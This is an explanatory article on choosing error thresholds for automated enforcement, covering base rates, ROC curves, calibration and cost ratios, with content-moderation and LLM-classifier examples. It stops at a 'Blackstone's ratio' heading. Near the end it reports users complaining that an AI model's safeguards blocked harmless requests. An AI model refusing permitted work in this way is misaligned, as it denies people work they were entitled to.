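# How to Set Acceptable Error Rates for Automated Rule Enforcement

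## The two errors and why rare violations make them hard to balance

Automated rule enforcement is the use of software to decide whether a post, payment, account or person has broken a rule, and to act on that decision. Social media companies use it against hate speech and scams, public agencies use it to flag suspected fraud, and AI companies use it to block requests that their policies forbid. The volumes are far too large for any human staff to review. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) draws on a complete day of public activity on Twitter (now X) in September 2022, a total of 375 million tweets.

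Such software sometimes penalises people who did nothing wrong and sometimes misses violations. For any given system, reducing one kind of error increases the other, so an institution that automates enforcement is choosing a mix of errors, even if nobody there discusses it as a choice.

### From score to action

An enforcement classifier is a model that scores how likely an item or a person is to have broken a rule. To use the scores, somebody has to choose a threshold (the score at or above which the system acts) and an action, such as deleting the post or suspending the account.

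According to *Adjusting Rule Scores*, a help page for the free spam filter Apache SpamAssassin, the filter checks each email against a list of rules (one looks for a run of exclamation marks in the subject line), adds up the points for every rule that matches, and marks the message as spam if the total reaches the threshold. The default threshold is 5.0, which the page calls "quite aggressive" and suitable for a single user. It advises internet providers to set a threshold of around 8.0 or 10.0, so the same filter can be stricter for a single user than for a provider's customers. Presumably the advice differs because a provider's mistakes affect many customers who never chose the setting, and whose legitimate mail varies much more than one person's.

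Each item ends in one of four outcomes. When the system acts on a real violation, that is a true positive; when it leaves an innocent item alone, that is a true negative. A false positive is an action taken against something or someone that broke no rule. A false negative, or miss, is a violation on which the system takes no action. Counting the four outcomes over many items gives the rates that people use to describe a system:

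- Prevalence is the share of all items that violate the rule.
- Recall is the share of all violations that the system acted on.
- The false positive rate is the share of all non-violating items that the system acted on.
- Precision is the share of the system's actions that were correct.

A false positive rate of 1% means that 1% of innocent items get removed, not that 1% of removals are wrong. The share of removals that are wrong also depends on how common violations are. Apache SpamAssassin's *FP%/FN% Percentages* reproduces test results in which the filter, at threshold 5.0, wrongly marked 9 of 29,452 legitimate emails (0.03%) and missed 688 of 27,908 spam emails (2.5%). Its precision, the share of marked emails that were actually spam, was 99.97%. But nearly half of the test mail was spam. If only 0.5% had been spam, the same two error rates would have given a precision of about 94%.

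Some platforms define prevalence by views instead. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes Pinterest's measure, the share of a day's views that went to violating content. Meta's published figure also counts views. A violating post that nobody sees adds nothing to these figures, which makes sense for measuring what users were exposed to. But the share of items is the better measure for working out how many people a system wrongs.

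### Overlapping scores and the separate choice of threshold

Errors happen because innocent and violating items can get the same score. For example, a joke between friends may use the same words as a real threat. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate this with eye pressure as a test for glaucoma. In their invented example, healthy eyes have readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. If the test flags every eye above a threshold, healthy eyes above it are false positives and diseased eyes below it are misses. Moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other, and no threshold eliminates both as long as the readings overlap.

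Signal detection theory is the general account of this situation, and it separates two things that ordinary talk of "accuracy" runs together: how far apart the humps are, and where somebody has put the line. The measure of distance is d′ ("d-prime"). In the simplest version of the theory both humps are bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025), a study of perception, gives the usual way to calculate it from observed results:

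d′ = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is about 1.28. A d′ of 0 means the scores carry no information about who broke the rule. The threshold does not appear in the formula because moving it changes both terms by the same amount.

Radar engineers in the Second World War faced the original version of this problem when they had to tell enemy aircraft from random interference. In the 1950s, Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall worked out much of the mathematics at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group. Wilson Tanner, John Swets and David Green then applied the theory to psychophysics, the study of how people detect faint sights and sounds (Acoustics Today, 2021).

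The theory's standard graph is the ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from radar). It plots recall against the false positive rate for every threshold a classifier could use. Strict thresholds lie at the bottom left, where the system rarely acts, and lenient ones at the top right, where it acts on nearly everything.

Changing the threshold moves a classifier along its curve but doesn't improve the curve. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with breast cancer screening. If a radiologist calls for further tests whenever the estimated chance of cancer is at least 5%, she might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% might catch 95 cancers and alarm 50 healthy women. The two pairs of rates give a d′ of about 1.7 and 1.6, which is practically the same curve, so she is calling for more tests without having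 become better at reading X-rays. Improving the classifier, for example with better training data or more context about each case, moves the humps further apart and raises the whole curve, so that recall rises at the same false positive rate. If a team reports that recall rose from 80% to 95%, readers therefore can't tell whether the model improved unless the team also reports how the false positive rate changed.

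People often summarise the curve by the area beneath it, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for perfect separation. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent item. It is a fair measure of how well a system separates violations from innocent items, but it is not a good way to judge how many of the system's actions will be wrong.

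### Ten million posts a day

Suppose that a platform receives 10 million posts a day and that 0.5% of them break a rule. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. One day's results look like this:

| | Removed | Left up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 45,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Innocent posts | 99,500 | 9,850,500 | 9,950,000 |
| Total | 144,500 | 9,855,500 | 10,000,000 |

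Precision is 45,000 out of 144,500, or about 31%, so more than two-thirds of removals are wrong. The classifier catches 90% of violations and wrongly removes only 1% of innocent posts. But innocent posts outnumber violations by 199 to 1, so that 1% amounts to 99,500 posts, more than twice the number of violations removed.

Overall accuracy, the share of posts the system handled correctly, is about 99.0%. A system that removed nothing would score 99.5%. Accuracy is therefore nearly useless here, because it mostly reflects how common innocent posts are.

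The general formula, which *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) uses to test detectors of AI-generated images, needs only prevalence (π), recall (R) and the false positive rate (F):

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

A post picked at random has odds of 1 to 199 of being a violation. A flag from the classifier multiplies those odds by recall divided by the false positive rate, which is 90 in the example. A flagged post therefore has odds of 90 to 199 of being a violation, well short of even. At this prevalence, a flag is more likely right than wrong only if the system flags violations at more than 199 times the rate at which it flags innocent posts.

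Neglecting this arithmetic is called the base-rate fallacy. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) notes that precision depends on prevalence in a way that ROC summaries do not. Each axis of the ROC curve is a rate within one group (violations or innocent items), so the curve looks the same whether violations make up half of the items or one in ten thousand. If the scores in the example follow two equal bell curves, d′ is about 3.6 and the area under the ROC curve is 0.995, an excellent result, even though more than two-thirds of the classifier's removals are wrong.

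A stricter threshold helps, at a price. Keeping the same two bell curves and moving only the threshold gives:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Correct removals | Wrong removals | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 99% | 10% | 49,500 | 995,000 | 5% |
| As in the example | 90% | 1% | 45,000 | 99,500 | 31% |
| Strict | 62% | 0.05% | about 31,200 | about 5,000 | 86% |

The strict setting produces about 94,500 fewer false positives a day but misses nearly 14,000 more violations. Keeping recall at 90% with so few false positives would take a better classifier, with a d′ of about 4.6. The best row depends on prevalence and on how bad each kind of error is, and signal detection theory has a formula that combines them. Real score distributions are rarely such tidy bell curves, so the direction and rough size of the tradeoff matter more than the exact figures.

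The same problem appears in published tests. *Fusion Under Component Failure* compared a single image detector with an ensemble, which pools several detectors. At a prevalence of 1%, which the paper describes as plausible for synthetic images in a general stream of content, the single detector's precision was 57% and the ensemble's was 13%. The ensemble's false positive rate was 9.4 times as high, while the published figures imply that its recall was only about 6% higher in relative terms. Anyone choosing by recall would have picked the ensemble, even though about 87% of its alerts would be false at that prevalence.

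*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) makes this argument about "high-risk" flags for rare violence in criminal justice. It points out that major validation studies of pretrial risk tools usually report the area under the ROC curve but seldom report precision at the threshold courts would use, which a judge who sees a flag needs to know.

The fullest real case comes from Twitter. Tonneau and colleagues asked trained native speakers to label representative samples of tweets in eight languages, and found that on average 0.29% were hateful under the platform's own policy. When they ran existing classifiers on the samples, no threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. GPT-5.1, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2025, reached high recall only with very low precision. About half of the hateful tweets fell within the top 3.2% of scores. That is good ranking, but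 if a system removed every tweet in that top 3.2%, very roughly one in twenty of the removed tweets would be hateful. Many of the false positives were insults and profanity aimed at no protected group, which the policy allowed and which are far more common than hate. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the scores are good enough to prioritize tweets for human review, but not to remove them without it. Newer models may well separate hateful tweets from the rest better, but it is hard to say how much better because the human labels used to define the two groups are inconsistent.

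### When reviewers disagree about what broke the rule

Every rate defined above assumes that somebody knows which items really broke the rule. Whether a patient has glaucoma usually becomes clear over time, but no later event will show whether a post broke a rule against hateful conduct. We can only rely on the judgement of people who read the rule and the post carefully, and those people disagree with each other.

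Platforms try to narrow the differences through how they write their rules. *CoPE* (2025), a paper on a language model for labelling content, explains that companies intend their policies for frontline reviewers to be black-and-white codes that leave as little as possible to individual judgement. Specialists who are allowed to weigh context see only a tiny fraction of cases. But the codes still contain phrases such as "directly attacks a protected group", and a reviewer has to decide whether a sarcastic reply does that.

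Even trained people working from a written policy agree only moderately. In the Twitter study, three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. *BAN-PL* (2023) reports a kappa of 0.59 for three trained moderators of the Polish site Wykop, who relabelled 134 posts from a public dataset of harmful content. They worked without the surrounding conversation they normally see, which may have lowered their agreement.

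Volunteer moderators of a single community also disagree, even though they share its rules and often its outlook. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) identifies only two studies that measured this directly, both on large Reddit discussion forums. When two moderators judged the same comment, they disagreed 23% of the time in one study and 13% in the other. The moderators' verdicts differed from what had actually happened to the comments on Reddit in 28% and 26% of cases, respectively. The samples were small (222 and 134 comments for the disagreement between moderators), but the two studies' results are close enough to take seriously.

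*The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed a much larger record of 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. In about one case in seven, moderators took opposite actions on the same item. That figure is a poor measure of human disagreement because nearly half of the disputed cases involved a bot. Some of the bots' errors were crude, such as removing a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a keyword filter matched the letters "tren". The figure also leaves out every case that only one moderator looked at, even if a colleague would have decided differently.

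The record does show clearly where moderators tend to disagree. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech and harassment were also over-represented among the disputes, whereas moderators seldom disputed formatting rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found a similar pattern with two annotators applying the moderation rules of Bluesky, another social network. They agreed on every post in the set chosen as safe, and most of their disagreements concerned rude, intolerant or threatening content. So the labels are least reliable close to the boundary of the rule, which is also where many of the scores a threshold has to divide are likely to lie.

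Labelling mistakes distort measured accuracy more when violations are rare. If reviewers of the 10 million posts recognise every real violation but also label 0.5% of the innocent posts as violations, they add 49,750 false labels to the 50,000 true ones. A classifier that never made an error would then appear to miss about half of all violations. Swets and colleagues also warn that measured accuracy comes out too high if the output of the system under test helps to settle what the truth was. This problem arises when reviewers can see the classifier's score before they label a post.

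## Calculating a threshold from costs and prevalence

Even with reliable labels and a full ROC curve, an institution still has to decide which point on the curve to use. Calculating the best point also requires the prevalence and the cost ratio, which is the number of false positives the institution considers as bad as one miss. The cost ratio is a value judgement that can't be derived from a classifier, but once someone has chosen it, the remaining steps are arithmetic.

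### The expected-cost rule

Let C_FP be the cost of one false positive and C_FN the cost of one miss, in any common unit, so that the cost ratio is C_FN / C_FP. With prevalence π, recall R and false positive rate F as before, the average cost per item is the frequency of each error times its cost:

expected cost = (1 − π) × F × C_FP + π × (1 − R) × C_FN

Now lower the threshold slightly. Recall rises by a small amount ΔR and the false positive rate by a small amount ΔF. The change is worth making if the misses it prevents cost more than the false positives it adds:

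π × ΔR × C_FN > (1 − π) × ΔF × C_FP

Each further step down the scale catches fewer violations per innocent item hit, so at some point the two sides become equal. Expected cost is lowest there:

ΔR / ΔF = ((1 − π) / π) × (C_FP / C_FN)

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve. It is also the likelihood ratio at the threshold, which is how many times as often that score occurs among violations as among innocent items. Swets and colleagues credit Peterson, Birdsall and Fox with deriving the formula in 1954.

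The rule becomes simpler if the classifier gives a calibrated score, one that people can read as a probability (of posts scored 0.8, about 80% are violations). Take a single post that has probability p of breaking the rule. Leaving it up has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Removal is cheaper when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is the usual reference for this version. Prevalence isn't in the formula only because a calibrated p already includes it. If one miss is as bad as 10 false positives, the system should act when p is above 1/11, or about 9%, which means removing many posts that probably don't break the rules. Anyone who finds that unacceptable for a given penalty probably thinks the cost ratio for that penalty is below 10.

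Both versions assume that correct decisions cost nothing. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) drops this assumption by defining C_FP as the extra cost of a false positive over a true negative, and C_FN as the extra cost of a miss over a true positive. This matters when catching a violation achieves little. If a harmful video has already spread everywhere by the time the system scores it, removing it is hardly better than missing it, so the threshold should be high however harmful the video is.

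Costs can also vary from item to item. In Elkan's example of card payments, refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 in customer annoyance and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. At those figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud exceeds about 40%, a $100 payment above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment above about 4%.

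### A worked example

Return to the platform with 10 million posts a day, of which 0.5% break a rule. This time the classifier is somewhat weaker, with a d′ of 3. Scores for innocent posts follow a bell curve centred on 0 and scores for violations follow one centred on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. Kaivanto and Steel give the best threshold for this case in closed form. With costs of zero for correct decisions, it is

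threshold = d′/2 + [ln((1 − π)/π) − ln(cost ratio)] / d′

For a cost ratio of 1, the threshold is 1.5 + 5.29/3, or 3.26. The table shows the results for three cost ratios at prevalences of 0.5% and 1%.

| Prevalence | Cost ratio | Act if probability exceeds | Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 50% | 3.26 | 40% | 0.055% | 78% |
| 0.5% | 10 | 9.1% | 2.50 | 69% | 0.63% | 36% |
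| 0.5% | 100 | 1.0% | 1.73 | 90% | 4.2% | 10% |
| 1% | 1 | 50% | 3.03 | 49% | 0.12% | 80% |
| 1% | 10 | 9.1% | 2.26 | 77% | 1.2% | 40% |
| 1% | 100 | 1.0% | 1.50 | 93% | 6.7% | 12% |

At 0.5% prevalence, raising the cost ratio from 10 to 100 catches about 10,300 more violations a day and wrongly removes about 354,000 more innocent posts, or about 34 for each extra violation caught. Choosing a ratio of 100 makes sense only for someone who really considers a missed violation 100 times as bad as a wrong removal.

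Precision is also much higher than the probability at which the system acts. With a cost ratio of 10, 36% of removals are correct overall, but posts just above the threshold have only a 9% chance of being violations. Precision averages over obvious and marginal cases, while moving the threshold changes the outcome only for the marginal ones.

Because the threshold depends on the logarithm of the cost ratio, a rough estimate of the ratio is often good enough. Suppose the true ratio is 10. Using the threshold for a ratio of 5 raises the expected cost about 6% above the minimum, and using the threshold for 20 raises it about 8%. Larger errors have a much greater effect. The threshold for a ratio of 1 raises the expected cost 42% above the minimum, and the threshold for 100 more than doubles it.

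The rule also helps decide whether to run a system at all. Taking action is better than doing nothing only if the cost ratio exceeds the number of wrong actions per correct one. The stronger classifier from the previous section made 99,500 wrong removals and 45,000 correct ones, so it does more good than harm only if a miss is more than about 2.2 times as bad as a false positive. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) discusses net benefit, a measure based on the same comparison. Net benefit is the share of all items correctly acted on, minus C_FP / C_FN times the share wrongly acted on. Doing nothing has a net benefit of zero.

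### When prevalence changes

Doubling prevalence lowers the best threshold by about 0.23, almost exactly as much as doubling the cost ratio would. A flag is now more likely to be right, so the system can act on weaker evidence. If the platform leaves its threshold at 2.50 (with a cost ratio of 10), precision rises from 36% to 53%, but the expected cost is about 6% higher than at the new best threshold because the system misses violations that it should catch.

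Bigger differences in prevalence matter far more. Kaivanto and Steel illustrate this with a hypothetical tuberculosis test that has a d′ of 1. They use a published estimate that a missed case is 400 times as bad as a false alarm. At the US prevalence they use, 0.05%, the best threshold produces a false positive rate of 1.6% and finds only 14% of cases. In Lusaka province in Zambia, where prevalence was 0.87%, the best threshold for the same test and the same weighting of errors produces a false positive rate of 78% and finds 96% of cases. Using the same threshold in both places would be a mistake, and a platform that uses one threshold on the raw score for every country or type of violation is likely to make a smaller version of it.

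When prevalence changes, the probability threshold for calibrated scores stays the same, but the scores need correcting. Elkan proved a correction for cases where only the base rate has changed and violations and innocent items each look the same as before. The correction multiplies the old odds by the new prevalence odds and divides by the old prevalence odds. When prevalence rises from 0.5% to 1%, a post that scored 9.1% has about a 17% chance of being a violation. Alternatively, the platform can keep the old scores and act above 4.7%.

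The assumption that each group looks the same as before often fails. *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection* (2026) tested models for detecting signs of poor practice in scripts that automate software development. One model's benchmark error rates implied a precision of 77.9% on a set of historical scripts, but the actual precision was 71.7% because the false positive rate had risen from 9.5% to 14.9%. Setting a threshold therefore requires labelled data from the place where the system will run, as well as a correction for prevalence.

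### Rules that avoid naming a cost ratio

Many institutions are reluctant to say how many innocent users one missed threat is worth. They can set a limit on something else, but any threshold still implies a cost ratio. Even choosing the threshold with the highest accuracy implies a ratio of 1, as Flores and colleagues point out. They reviewed 2,610 papers from three machine learning conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, appearing in more than half of the relevant papers.

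The best-known alternative is the Neyman–Pearson criterion, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, which caps the false positive rate and maximises recall under that cap. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* explains that the criterion treats prevalence as unknown and that the best rule is again to act above a certain likelihood ratio. The criterion is attractive for enforcement because an innocent person's risk stays the same no matter how many other people break the rules. *The Contribution of Bayesian Methods in Solving the Paradoxes of Classical Statistical Tests in Biomedical Research* quotes Neyman and Pearson's hope that, with such a rule, "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong", and their caution that the rule does not show whether a particular decision is correct.

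An institution can also fix a minimum precision or the amount of work its reviewers can do. The next table compares all these rules with the expected-cost rule on the same classifier. The implied cost ratio is the ratio at which each threshold would minimize expected cost.

| Rule | Threshold at 0.5% / 1% prevalence | Recall at 0.5% / 1% | Implied cost ratio at 0.5% / 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost ratio of 10 | 2.50 / 2.26 | 69% / 77% | 10 / 10 |
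| False positive rate of at most 1% | 2.33 / 2.33 | 75% / 75% | 17 / 8 |
| Precision of at least 90% | 3.61 / 3.35 | 27% / 36% | 0.35 / 0.39 |
| Review the top 10,000 posts a day | 3.88 / 4.29 | 19% / 10% | 0.16 / 0.02 |

A cap on the false positive rate works badly when violations are very rare. If prevalence falls to 0.05%, the platform still removes almost 100,000 innocent posts a day under the 1% cap, but precision is less than 4%. The implied cost ratio is then about 168, even though nobody's judgment of the harm of a miss has changed. Under the cap, innocent users also don't benefit when the classifier improves. If d′ rises from 3 to 4, recall rises from 75% to 95% but the false positive rate stays at 1%. At the cost ratio that the cap originally implied, the better classifier would have a false positive rate of about 0.44% and a recall of 92%.

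A minimum precision is easier to explain to the public, since it limits the share of punished people who did nothing wrong. But a floor of 90% may imply a stronger preference for avoiding wrong removals than the institution intends. In the example, it implies that a wrong removal is nearly three times as bad as a miss, and it leaves almost three-quarters of violations up. The floor also applies to the average, so correct decisions in easy cases can offset bad decisions elsewhere. A platform that removes 9,000 pieces of blatant spam without error could add 1,000 removals of political speech, all of them wrong, and still report 90%. Setting a separate floor for each rule prevents accuracy under one rule from offsetting errors under another.

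Fixing the workload is sensible when reviewers are scarce, but it moves the threshold in the wrong direction. When violations double, more posts have high scores, so the cut-off for the top 10,000 rises and recall falls by half. If violations become ten times rarer, nearly four in five of the posts that reviewers see are innocent. The tiny cost ratios in the table suggest that the platform should hire more reviewers, not that anyone thinks an unnecessary review is worse than a missed violation. A daily quota is much harder to defend when the system punishes people automatically, because whether it acts against one person then depends on what everybody else posted that day.

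These limits tend to overlap in practice. *Operationalizing AI for Good* (2025) describes a classifier that picks out relevant articles for a humanitarian organisation to review. The original requirement was a recall of at least 85%. After tests showed how much reviewing this would involve, the team switched to minimum precision levels, which look like quality standards but mostly served to manage workload. The minimum for English was 90%, which limited the expected increase in labelling work to eightfold. The team accepted 80% for Arabic and 62% for French because there were fewer articles in those languages.

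Teams that don't want to choose any of these limits often maximise F1, a single score that combines precision and recall. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) notes that this requires trying many thresholds, whereas the expected-cost rule gives the threshold directly once the scores are calibrated. In the study of automation scripts, thresholds tuned for F1 on the benchmark lowered F1 on outside data. I would expect a threshold tuned this way to match an institution's values only by luck, because the calculation doesn't include them.

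### One decision from several classifiers

A moderation system often combines several classifiers, such as ones for weapons, rude gestures and children. A platform then writes a rule such as "remove if there is a child and either a weapon or violence". Each classifier needs its own threshold, and the thresholds interact. If a system removes a post whenever any of nine independent classifiers flags it, and each has a false positive rate of 0.1%, the combined rate is about 0.9%.

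Son, Baek and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization*, developed a method for setting all the thresholds together. It maximises recall while keeping precision at or above a minimum, for which they suggest the precision of human moderators. The method first replaces each score with its rank, because a score of 0.42 may be high for one classifier and low for another. It then adjusts the thresholds in small steps. A post is either above or below a threshold, so a small step usually has no measurable effect on the result. The method therefore treats posts close to a threshold as partly flagged when it works out which way to move the thresholds. It also adds a penalty whenever precision drops below the minimum.

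On a Korean hate speech dataset with nine categories and a precision target of 90%, the method reached a recall of 94.4%. Setting every threshold to 0.5 gave 90.7%, as did a model trained specifically for the combined policy. At a target of 95%, the 0.5 thresholds fell short on precision, and the specially trained model had slightly higher recall than the method, at 86.9% against 85.1%. Son and colleagues also tested the method on 23,596 moderation cases from Azar, a social app. At 98.5% precision, recall was 6.5% higher in relative terms than with thresholds that the company's experts had set by hand. Son and colleagues appear to have tuned and tested the thresholds on the same data, so the true gains may be smaller. Still, the comparison with the experts is a good reason to set such thresholds together rather than one at a time.

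### The cheapest moderator in the Safety-Flag benchmark

The same cost calculation can compare whole systems. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) combined seven existing safety benchmarks into one test of language models as content moderators. Each benchmark supplies about 200 items, roughly half of them harmful, and the items include prompts, conversations and statements about social groups. The model decides whether to flag each item and reports its confidence. Hu tested six general-purpose models, four "guard" models built for moderation and three reference models outside the main ranking.

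Models with similar overall scores can make very different errors. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of harmless items and missed 54% of harmful ones. All four guard models raised fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model, but ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

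To compare models, Hu uses the expected-cost formula with the cost of a false alarm set to 1:

R = (1 − π) × FA + π × λ × Miss

In this formula, R is cost, not recall, FA is the false positive rate, Miss is the share of harmful items missed, and λ is the cost ratio. Qwen2.5-32B, with a false positive rate of 18.6% and a miss rate of 8.7%, has the lowest cost of the general-purpose models in most conditions. Gemma-2-9B has the lowest cost when harm is both common and costly to miss, and OLMo does when harm is rare. The published error rates imply that OLMo has the lowest cost below a prevalence of about 16% if λ is 1, and below about 2% if λ is 10.

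However, the comparison leaves out the option of flagging nothing, which costs π × λ. Wherever OLMo has the lowest cost of the six general-purpose models, flagging nothing costs even less. One of the reference models, gpt-4.1-mini, has lower rates of both false alarms (5.7%) and misses (24.9%) than OLMo. But at a prevalence of 0.5%, even gpt-4.1-mini beats flagging nothing only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. At 5% prevalence and a cost ratio of 1, no model in the main results table beats flagging nothing.

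These results apply to each model's default yes-or-no answer. Moving the threshold on a model's flag probability could make it more useful at low prevalence. The models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and their error rates depend on the wording of the test. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the more common type of error changed in 4 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The ranking therefore matters less than the method, and anyone using the method should include doing nothing as an option.

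### When scores are not probabilities

The simple probability rule fails if the scores are not calibrated, and raw scores from machine learning models usually aren't. The usual check is to group predictions by score and compare the scores in each group with how often the predicted event happened. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces an example from 1920. Of 15 forecasts that gave a 40–49% chance of rain, 8 came true, or 53%, so those forecasts were slightly too low.

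Overconfidence is the more common problem in language models. An overconfident classifier gives scores too close to 0 and 1. Suppose the cost ratio is 10, so the system should act above 9.1%, and posts with a raw score of 1% turn out to be violations 15% of the time. The system leaves those posts up when it should remove them. At the high end, a platform that wants to be 95% sure before suspending an account would suspend people on much weaker evidence than it intends. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) likewise warns that fixed cost thresholds become unreliable when probabilities are overconfident.

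Temperature scaling is the simplest repair for language models. The model's raw score is first written as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and then divided by a single number T, the temperature:

calibrated log-odds = raw log-odds / T

A T above 1 pulls every probability towards 50%. Engineers choose T by testing different values on labelled items held out of training and keeping the one that makes the probabilities best fit the labels. With a T of 2.7, a raw score of 1% becomes about 15%, as in the example above. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) found that Google's Gemma 3 12B needed a T of 3.3 on a set of questions about the latitude of places.

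Every general-purpose model in Safety-Flag was overconfident. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and tested it on the other half. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, and they reduced calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The models' flagging decisions stayed the same, because dividing log-odds by the temperature never moves a score across 50% or changes the order of the items. But with a probability threshold other than 50%, temperature scaling changes which items the system acts on, which is why it corrects the cost rule.

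Half of the Safety-Flag items are harmful, so a temperature fitted on them gives probabilities that apply when half of all content is harmful. If the actual prevalence is 0.5%, a calibrated score of 90% corresponds to a real probability of only about 4%. An institution therefore has to either calibrate on a representative sample or calibrate on a balanced test set and then apply Elkan's correction for prevalence.

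Other methods fit a more flexible curve from raw scores to probabilities. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression fits a series of steps that never go down. Silva Filho and colleagues caution that applying an S-shaped curve directly to overconfident probabilities can make them worse, and that it spoils scores that are already calibrated. They recommend beta calibration, whose curve has three adjustable parameters and can leave calibrated scores unchanged.

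A platform can skip calibration and search for the threshold directly. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes calculating the total cost at every candidate threshold on labelled validation data, then choosing the threshold with the lowest total. This works even when the scores can't be read as probabilities, as long as higher scores tend to go with violations. But the platform has to repeat the search whenever the costs or the prevalence change, whereas a calibrated classifier needs only a new threshold or a simple correction to its scores. Calibration is probably worth the effort for a platform with many rules and penalties.

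## Deciding how much each error costs, and who decides

Somebody has to supply the cost ratio for the expected-cost rule, but often nobody writes it down. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, observes that decision makers in health care are often unable or reluctant to reveal the ratio their decisions imply, and that some don't know it themselves. Setting the ratio is partly a factual matter, since an institution can estimate how much harm each error does, but it also requires a judgement about how to weigh harm to one group of people against harm to another.

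### What goes into each cost

On 6 March 2020, Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks to stop people profiting from the COVID-19 emergency. Douek (2021), in *Governing Online Speech*, a law review article about platform moderation, recounts what followed. Facebook's automated systems hampered volunteers who were sewing masks for medical workers, while scammers' mask ads kept running. One rule produced both errors at once, and in both cases the harm went well beyond the advertiser. The main components of each cost are these:

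| Component | For a miss | For a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | What the violation does to a victim | What the penalty does to the person who wrongly receives it |
| Reach | How many people the violation affects before something else stops it | How many people lose a post, account or service they wanted |
| Reversibility | Whether victims can recover (a bank may refund stolen money, but nobody can recall a leaked photograph) | Whether an appeal can restore what the person lost while it still matters |
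| Effects on people who were never flagged | Victims who leave, and users who stop trusting the service | People who hear about the mistake and avoid saying lawful things |

Suppose a scam advertisement reaches 20,000 people before user reports bring it down, and one viewer in 10,000 loses $400. A miss then costs $800. If wrongly blocking an honest advertisement costs the seller $40 in lost sales, a miss costs 20 times as much as a wrongful block, and the platform should block any advertisement with more than a 4.8% chance of being a scam. Now suppose each wrongful block also leads other sellers to advertise less, at a cost of another $40. The ratio falls to 10, and the threshold rises to 9.1%.

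The second $40 is a guess, as any figure for chilled speech or lost trust will be. But leaving the effect out amounts to guessing zero, which is probably worse. The guess can also be rough. In the earlier worked example, a cost ratio that was wrong by a factor of two raised the expected cost by only 6% to 8%.

Money works less well as a measure for a rule against threats or harassment. It is more natural to ask directly how many wrongly deleted posts would be as bad as one threat that reaches its target. People will give very different answers, and some will be thinking of a deleted joke while others are thinking of a deleted news report. It helps to agree on what a typical false positive looks like before asking for a number.

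### Errors that nobody hears about

People are also more likely to notice misses than false positives. A journalist can find scam advertisements by scrolling through a feed, and victims can report them to the police. When a platform wrongly deletes a post, outsiders can no longer see it and may suspect that the author did break the rule. Someone who decides not to post at all leaves no evidence.

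This can greatly distort the cost ratio. Suppose the true ratio is 10, and the people who set the threshold hear about half of the misses but only one in 20 of the wrong removals. If they weigh only the errors they hear about, they will act as if the ratio were 100. On the example platform, that would cause the 354,000 additional wrong removals a day calculated earlier.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. When an AI company's safeguards block a harmless request, a paying customer notices immediately. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Anthropic's model Claude partly because of such interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A harmful request that gets through may look like any other conversation, and the damage may come much later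 or never. Commercial pressure then favours a looser threshold. In either case, complaints are a poor guide to the cost ratio unless the institution first works out which errors would never produce a complaint.

### Blackstone's ratio

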